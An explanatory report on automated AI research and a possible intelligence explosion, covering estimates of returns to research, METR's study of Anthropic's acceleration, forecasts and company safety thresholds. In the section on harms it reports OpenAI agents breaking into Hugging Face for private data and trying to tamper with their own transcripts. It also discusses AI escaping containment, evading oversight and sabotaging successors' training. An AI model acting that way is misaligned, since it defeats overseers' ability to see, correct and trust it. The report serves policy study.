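Other errors could make r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, including by giving it better tools. A more capable AI researcher may also contribute more than the model used to estimate r allows, because one genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which could make r too high or too low.

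Economists have tested models of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the calculation. If a is greater than b, the equation predicts infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible. The tenfold figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of what r = 1.4 would mean than as a forecast.

### Computing power, data and slow experiments

The calculation also leaves out every research input except labour. A company with millions of AI researchers would still have to run all their experiments on its existing chips. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

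Experiments may not have to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and better methods might let them predict more. But a small test may reveal little about what works in a frontier model. Chan and colleagues say only more data can settle the question. Of all the frictions, the need for larger experiments could most easily overturn their conclusion, because it could prevent an explosion even if r were well above 1.

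Training data is the next possible limit. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Companies have found a way around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. AI research has some of the same advantage, because an agent can change a program, run it and measure the result without waiting for biological experiments, as it would have to in drug development.

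Some research tasks may resist automation, and by Amdahl's law those tasks would limit the overall speedup. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study which found that automation can overcome this limit if it spreads quickly enough. That study assumed rapid automation of both hardware and software research, so it only indirectly supports an explosion through software alone. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

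Slow processes such as training runs also limit the acceleration. In the supplement's calculation, each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, but a frontier training run can take that long. Most of the acceleration would therefore have to come from shorter runs or from repeated improvements to an existing model.

The participants at CSET's workshop had four different views of how these forces would play out. The first two, an "explosion" and a "fizzle", correspond to r above 1 and r below 1. In the third, overall progress stays at a manageable speed because of Amdahl's law. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress could then be very fast with people still central to it. The model behind r can't represent this case, because it assumes that AI does everything.

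### Why more evidence may not settle the argument

CSET doubts that these disagreements will shrink as evidence accumulates, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. If AI models are bad at operating a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees a shortage of good software tools that companies will soon fix. If AI takes over a larger share of research tasks each year, the person who expects fast progress sees a trend towards full automation. The person who expects slow progress thinks that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and will soon run out of them.

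Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence of this kind. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents beat human experts when the task took two hours but did worse when it took eight. Real research is also messier than a test, since goals are often ambiguous and it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm helped.

CSET suggests tracking AI's progress through four levels of research skill: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 it knew of benchmarks for the first two levels but none for the last two, so evidence about the last two might appear only shortly before full automation. How quickly AI moves between the lower levels could provide an earlier, though less direct, warning.

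Participants also disagreed about how much automated AI research would matter outside AI companies. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research could do most other things too. Others expected companies to need costly new data for each field and many trials in the real world. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar point about self-improving models in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. A program can easily check whether a chess move is legal, but the real world is "way messier". If the sceptics are right, rapid progress inside companies would take time to have effects elsewhere, and governments could use that time to respond.

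### Earlier cures and three kinds of harm

The three documents discuss risks much more than benefits. Bengio and colleagues mention AI's uses in healthcare, science and education, but these are benefits of AI in general. CSET's reasons for studying automated research are almost all about risk. Chan and colleagues are the most specific about benefits. They write that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, along with technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing, and might also speed up AI safety research. They include what would be lost by delaying progress among the things policymakers should weigh, but they don't estimate it.

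The first harm they expect is that AI's capabilities would grow faster than society can adapt. Defenders might keep up in cybersecurity, where AI can speed up both attacks and repairs. Defense is harder in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. A model that is very capable in biology could also arrive before the safeguards that prevent people from misusing it.

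The second harm is the loss of human oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to recognise them. AI systems with the wrong goals could then "poison" the development of their successors, or escape the environments meant to contain them.

Chan and colleagues use the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as their example of an escape. OpenAI's agents broke in to obtain private information, and they also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which supervisors rely on to find out what agents have done. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also published reports of incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

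The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but it has little bearing on the idea of poisoned successors, because the agents were taking tests, not building a new model. It also falls short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. In February, they had concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause such a loss of control. They had seen only rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviours, such as evading oversight, mostly in laboratory settings. Five months later, agents combined several of these behaviours and affected a real company.

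The third harm is to the checks that keep any one group from becoming too powerful. Those checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outperform everyone else. A country with a modest military lead might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. People with secret access to the best models could use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

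Faster progress makes a lead more valuable. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by four months. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. CSET also warns that companies might keep their best models to themselves for longer, because those models would help them stay ahead.

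All three harms could be smaller than this. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general. New technologies would still need physical experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these points, and their case for acting rests on the size of the possible harm more than on its likelihood.

### What companies would report

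Their first priority for policy is visibility. The most useful evidence exists only inside AI companies, and Chan and colleagues find that companies' voluntary reports are incomplete and uneven. They want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors, since current laws leave gaps here. The information would help to answer three questions:

| Question | What companies would report |
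|---|---|
| Could an intelligence explosion happen? | How far computing power, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold research back, and how spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers |
| Has one begun? | The share of research contributions that come from AI, and how quickly algorithms become more efficient |
| Do people still have oversight? | How the company decides to widen its internal use of AI, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, how people supervise it, and any incidents |

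To estimate r, analysts need to know how a company divides its spending between research labour and computing power. If the company doubles both and then makes faster progress, analysts can't tell from its total budget which one was responsible.

CSET also wants better information but is more cautious about making companies provide it. Some participants with government experience said frontier developers already shared a good deal informally. A legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what is shared, and it could lock in measurements that soon become obsolete. CSET suggests that a disclosure system could have two tiers, with detailed reports for the government and more general ones for the public. It also suggests broader protections for whistleblowers. Most existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct and do little for an employee who sees something alarming but legal.

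The caution made more sense when companies had less to report. Now that AI does a substantial part of the research, a government that relies on companies volunteering information could lose it just when a company has the most reason to withhold it. Governments could require reports and still talk with companies informally, and regulators could revise the list of measurements as they learn more.

In addition to reports, Chan and colleagues suggest that independent assessors could evaluate a model before a company uses it internally, or work inside the company to audit or supervise its research. The paper compares this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has resident inspectors. The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or passes a threshold, which the paper doesn't specify.

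### Powers to slow research, and how governments could abuse them

The second priority is the ability to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider making further development conditional on adequate safety measures, such as reliable monitoring of automated research. Governments could also limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, an idea close to the waiting period that others proposed soon afterwards. Some tests might have to run on computers with no connection to the outside world.

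Data centres would be important for enforcing these rules. Governments could supervise the ones that run automated research and agree procedures with their operators for pausing particular jobs in an emergency. Pausing jobs would be less drastic than shutting down a whole data centre, which might also be serving hospitals and banks. But an operator would need to know which jobs were research, and the company running them might have reasons to hide this.

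Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such powers. A badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. That company would then pull ahead just when a lead was most valuable, so a measure against the first two harms would make the third worse.

The paper doesn't explain how to prevent this. A rule that applied automatically to every company above a published threshold would leave less room for favouritism than one that relied on an official's judgement, but it would be harder to adapt to surprises. Chan and colleagues also admit that they can't yet say precisely what would count as an intelligence explosion. Until someone can define the trigger for such a rule, a government that wants to act quickly will probably need to give officials some discretion, and will therefore need some outside check on how they use it.

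Governments could also influence research without slowing it, by using tax incentives, prizes or a share of public computing power to direct AI towards safety research or treatments for neglected diseases. They could also promise in advance to buy useful products. These measures carry less risk of abuse than a power to stop a company's work, but they would do little to limit the overall pace of research.

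Any country that slows its own companies will worry about other countries. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments share information about incidents, negotiate agreements and fund research on how to verify them. They also want countries to clarify whether and how they would try to deter a rival from scaling up automated research. CSET is more openly competitive, noting that controls on computing power could let the United States and its allies slow their competitors, and that intelligence agencies could collect information on foreign companies. Countries targeted by these measures might find it harder to trust offers of cooperation.

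### Preparing before it starts

The third priority is to prepare society to adapt. Governments could write emergency plans for mass unemployment, an international crisis or a loss of control, and learn to use AI safely in their own work so they can respond faster. They could fund medical defences against AI-enabled biological threats, which would also help against natural epidemics. CSET calls such measures "low-regret", and most would be useful even if r turned out to be 0.8.

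Other preparations would protect people from their own governments. Chan and colleagues propose requiring government AI systems to follow the law and publishing key information about how those systems work. They also want citizens and civil society groups to have timely access to AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses.

Safeguards like these can take years to establish. In the supplement's calculation, the pace of progress rises tenfold within 17 months of full automation, so a government that began drafting laws at that point could still be debating them when the 17 months ended. Bengio and colleagues describe the opposite danger as part of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. In response, Chan and colleagues propose that governments design the rules and emergency powers in advance, and activate them only as evidence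 of the benefits and risks emerges.

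## METR's study of Anthropic and the forecasts of timing

Chan and colleagues started their calculation at the point when AI does all of the research. On 5 November 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published a study of an earlier stage, in which people still run the research with AI's help. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, METR investigated because such a speed-up could make extreme and risky capabilities appear suddenly.

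### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's list of what its staff could see, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to share.

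In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. They did depend on it, so the public can follow one measurement reasonably well but has to take a set of judgements largely on trust.

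### Two years of progress in one

METR measured progress using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. It found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, scores would rise almost as much in one year as they used to in two.

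METR's overall estimate, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to uncutnews.ch, most of the staff who worked on the study hold this view, though they had thought beforehand that a clear acceleration would be surprising. They expected good ideas to become harder to find and progress to depend on computing power, so a faster pace would need a remarkable increase in something else.

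Part of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A regulator who relied on public releases could reach the same conclusion months after Anthropic's staff had reason to doubt it.

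The size of the measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index, across all companies, began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. METR's main baseline starts a month earlier, so the doubling at Anthropic seems to come on top of that acceleration. But Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote a second comparison from the study that goes back further: Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. This comparison may make the acceleration look larger, because those two years include some months of slower growth across the industry and, as METR itself warns, Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low.

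The estimate also depends on where the old trend ends. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it estimated the new rate at 1.86 times the earlier one if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6, which left only about two months of data. METR had a full year of data, so its figure is much steadier, though a year is still short for a trend that depends on a handful of models.

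### How much of the rise comes from AI

Infobae reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives the same figure and METR's warning that it is very uncertain.

There are two ways to turn that share into a speed, both of which set the old pace at 1 and the new pace at 2. The first adds the contributions. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, it added 0.8, so AI alone would have brought Anthropic to 1.8 times its old pace. The second multiplies them, since causes can multiply each other, as when better tools make a larger staff more productive. In that case AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the factor for everything else is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, which multiply to 2.

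| Total pace, compared with before | AI alone, by addition | AI alone, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

Addition fits METR's measure better because the index expresses progress in points per year, and one can divide extra points between causes. But neither Infobae nor Salvaggio describes a calculation that would settle the matter.

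Whether a rule that takes effect at 2 times the old pace would apply depends on what it counts. If it counts the company's total pace, METR's central estimate reaches the trigger. If it counts only the part due to AI, the estimate falls short whether that part is calculated by addition (1.8) or by multiplication (1.74). The total would have to reach 2.25 by addition, or 2.38 by multiplication, before the rule applied. A rule could also compare the company's pace with what it would be today if the company stopped using AI. By addition, Anthropic would then run at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI.

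Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold of this kind, and Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the company seems to have crossed it already. METR's range is consistent with both that view and the opposite one, because AI's part would be far below 2 at a total of 1.3 and well above 2 at a total of 3.

The 80% is also harder to check than the 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. It also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace. But there are other possible causes, such as a good new algorithm or better use of existing chips, and the public can't see how METR weighed them. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Todd similarly argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI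 acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos Preview's jump. So the 80% applies to October 2026, not to the whole year before it.

### Faster staff and a faster company

An estimate based on employees' own reports would be much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. In February, the median answer for Opus 4.6 was 2 times. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

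There is good reason to distrust such answers. In an earlier METR survey (2026), technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but their speed by 3 times. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind its past findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if every employee really worked 4 times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, because experiments would still need computing power and time. By the same estimate, a company would need its staff to work between 5 and 6 times as fast to double its progress. The author didn't believe that Mythos had made employees 4 times as productive, and put the true figure at about 1.55.

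A different method starts from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that each researcher's output has more than doubled. But 8 times the code needn't mean 8 times the research. Suppose code accounts for a third of what goes into research output, and the rest stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of 2, the cube root of 8. If half of the code is padding, useful code has increased only 4 times, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

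The result therefore depends on the quality of the code, and Anthropic says the figure of 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa. Still, a multiplier of roughly 1.5 to 2 for output per researcher is much easier to reconcile with METR's estimate for the company than the multiplier of 12 from the Slack polls.

### What Anthropic removed

The most serious objection to the study is that outsiders can't check it. METR concedes in its summary that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to put it together.

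Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details are commercially sensitive, and that a full account of what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

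The second argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method but weaker for evidence that would mainly help outsiders judge whether the conclusions are right. Only Anthropic and METR know how much of the missing material is of each kind. Governments wouldn't necessarily face the same choice, because officials could read a full version in confidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for that version.

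Anthropic has already agreed to different terms for other work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for things like customer data and some details of model architecture. Earlier that month, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators embedded in the companies, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

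### Computing power and the share sale

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes for himself in Hyperdimensional, reports some sceptics' view that the growth in Anthropic's capabilities seems to come from its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. METR's answer covers only training compute. Ball points out that AI agents also need computing power to write software, design experiments and produce training data, and that every frontier developer has greatly increased its computing power for such work since METR's baseline period.

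This is consistent with METR's 80%, because running agents on more chips is one of the ways AI contributes to research, but it affects what to expect next. Suppose a company had to spend 10 times as much on agents to double its pace. If the next doubling cost another 10 times as much, the acceleration would last only as long as investors were willing to pay for it. If better software let the same chips run more and better agents, the acceleration could continue without more money from investors.

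The study's timing also raised suspicion, because Anthropic was about to go public, with a target valuation that Salvaggio puts at $1.4 trillion. An outside report that its progress had doubled might well attract investors. Salvaggio calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic" and says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors.

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies do give it access and tokens. McCandlish says that the work began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, it said that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group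 says*. These criticisms make it unlikely that METR was trying to please Anthropic. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic decided which parts of the evidence the public, including investors, could read.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

Salvaggio mainly criticizes what the index measures. A benchmark can contain only problems that fit into a test, and in assessments like these a program can usually check the answer. Developers also train models on such problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer, and the training makes successful kinds of answer more likely. Rising scores may therefore show that models have become better at this kind of work, which includes a lot of coding, without showing that they can decide what is worth investigating.

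He supports this with an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they didn't respond to feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. The authors rejected both results. Salvaggio compares such agents to a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker, because they share the same training and tend to repeat each other's ideas. A self-improving system would need a source of variety.

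METR lists the same weakness among the reasons its estimate may be too high. To show how large the gap can be, METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. METR also lists reasons its estimate may be too low, including evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

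Two cases are too few to show what agents can't do. And the experiment tested agents working alone, whereas METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. A model with poor judgement can still double the pace of a researcher with good judgement. Salvaggio's argument is therefore much stronger against predictions of full RSI than against METR's estimate. Ball makes a related point. He suspects that human researchers, following goals set by managers, very often specify the well-specified tasks, and he sees almost no evidence of AI planning and building its own successor.

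### What the companies count

The companies also publish their own indicators, which measure how much of the work AI does rather than how fast the work goes. The best known is Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads, 26%. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This system works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

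Neither indicator converts easily into a pace of research. AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and save almost no time if those tasks were not delaying the research, or lead very few and double the pace by helping with all the others. The companies also rate themselves, and Anthropic has used its own models to do so.

People extrapolate from these figures anyway. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's calculation from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. The timing depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August would reach 100% around November 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points would pass 90% in early 2027. Both projections depend on the last tasks being no harder to automate than the first, which people who expect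 slow progress deny. Even at 100%, people would still supervise and approve the work.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months later. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks were too short to measure anything longer reliably.

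*METR Time Horizons* calculates that among recent models the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. It also considers a return to the older doubling time of seven months by the end of 2026. A model with a 16-hour horizon would need about seven more doublings to handle a task that takes a person a working year (about 2,000 hours). That would take around two years at the faster rate and four at the slower one.

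A model that succeeds on half of such tasks couldn't work unsupervised, and METR chose tasks with clear goals. Epoch AI therefore looks for acceleration in several measures, including its own index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics index. The two general measures are reasonably consistent in showing that progress sped up during 2024. METR's study of Anthropic suggests a second acceleration from late 2025, but much of the evidence for it comes from models that Epoch can't test.

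### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A pace that has doubled once may not double again. In July 2026, METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a new paper. The paper models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration without outside help. The answer depends on the returns to research effort, r.

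A single doubling in a company's pace of progress may not last. Suppose that each doubling in software quality makes further progress twice as hard, and that AI assistance doubles the company's pace once, after which its research effort stops growing. By the time the software is twice as good, the pace will have fallen back to its original level. Only continued growth in research effort would prevent that.

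METR's study found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and no strongly diminishing returns. METR concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it also says that it isn't confident in this assessment, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders know little about the evidence that matters most for whether the loop will continue.

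### Dates from 2027 to 2050

Forecasts of what comes next differ by more than two decades. The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of experts in April and May.

| Forecaster | What would have happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whom Salvaggio cites | AI is as good as the best people at AI research | about the start of 2027 |
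| Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | end of 2027 |
| OpenAI (a goal) | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least equals the best experts in every field | 2030 or earlier |
| Redwood Research | AI reaches parity in AI research | about 2031 |
| Kwa, in METR's *Notes* | AI does 99% of AI research | about 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (median) | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

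The effect of definitions is clearest when one person dates two different milestones. Patel leaves up to about three years between AI that matches the best AI researchers and AI that matches the best experts in everything. The Redwood Research author expected AI to take over coding in about four years and to reach parity in AI research in about five. On this evidence, definitions account for perhaps one to three years of the difference between forecasts.

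The remaining differences between the forecasts reflect real disagreement. Todd and Kwa date almost the same event, the near-complete automation of AI research, four or five years apart. Some of that gap may come from newer evidence, because Kwa published his forecast in February 2026, before Mythos and METR's study. A single measurement can also change a forecast a lot. According to the Redwood Research author, the estimate for automated coding would have fallen from four years to about 1.3 if Mythos had really made Anthropic's staff 4 times as productive.

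A stricter definition does not explain why the experts' forecast of 2050 is later than Patel's forecast of 2030. The institute's test covers every mainly non-physical occupation and not just AI research, but Patel's milestone is at least as demanding, since AI would have to equal the best experts and not merely beat 90% of professionals. The true gap between the forecasts is wider than 20 years, because the experts gave 2050 on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. Their median chance of that was 80%, so without the condition they would reach an even chance later than 2050.

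Patel and the panel disagree mostly about whether AI that excels at AI research would soon be good at everything else, the same question that divided CSET's workshop. Patel expects that it would, within a few years. Someone who fully accepts METR's estimate could still agree with the panel.

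## Self-improvement thresholds in company safety frameworks

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled has a practical consequence because Anthropic's safety framework includes a rule about doubling. A safety framework names dangerous capabilities in advance and sets out what the company will do when its models acquire them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks, and all three companies include a threshold for self-improvement. They began publishing these documents voluntarily, though some laws now require them.

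### Replacing researchers or speeding up research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for "Automated R&D in key domains", which the company currently assesses only for AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

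OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. The framework defines this as either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a sustained speed-up, in which an improvement as big as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months.

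The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also treats speed and automation separately. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework gives no number for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

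| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration that counts | Twice the earlier rate | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months (Critical) | "Substantially" above historical rates |
| Automation that counts | All research scientists and engineers | A superhuman research scientist (Critical) | Any team that improves AI |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
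| What follows | A published risk analysis, and outside review if the public version leaves out too much | Stronger security at High, and a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

A company whose pace had doubled because of AI could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far below the speed that OpenAI calls Critical. It might well have reached OpenAI's High level, but for self-improvement that level brings only security controls, which help against theft of the model but much less against a model that sabotages the research it is doing for OpenAI. In cybersecurity, the High level probably also brings safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version.

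### How much faster "double" is

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, a company normally triples both its training computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company moving at double the rate would reach 81 in one year.

This is much harder than doubling the pace of research on algorithms. If AI did that and computing power grew as before, a year would bring a 27-fold gain (3 × 9), which is only 1.5 times the old rate, since 27 = 9^1.5. To reach 81, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which normally takes three years. Reaching 81 by buying far more chips wouldn't count, because Anthropic requires automation to be a substantial cause.

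Anthropic has reworded the test twice since February 2026. The first wording referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes that people could have read this as a doubling of researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities.

Under the July change, AI does not cross the threshold if Anthropic's overall pace of progress stays the same. Suppose good ideas have become so hard to find that Anthropic would progress at half its old speed without AI, and AI restores the old speed. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise be, but the results would show no acceleration. Anthropic decided not to count this case because the two effects might continue to cancel out.

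That is reasonable if the aim is to detect the start of an intelligence explosion. But half of the progress in this example depends on AI, and the staff may understand the work no better than staff at a company that had sped up. A threshold for losing oversight would need to count such a case. Anthropic concedes that the acceleration test "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

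### From "no" in September to "may imminently" in November

Anthropic's earlier policy, in force until February 2026, set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A complete rewrite of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect two weeks later.

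Version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level research. A separate threshold still covers part of the old concern, applying to AI systems that have extensive access inside a company and could plausibly sabotage the training of their successors. But Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold soon after admitting that it could barely show its models were below it, and the new threshold for automated research is considerably higher.

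Within months of the new threshold's introduction, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet it. The company's system card of 22 September 2026, a report on a model's abilities and risks, had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November. The amendment added a warning, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration.

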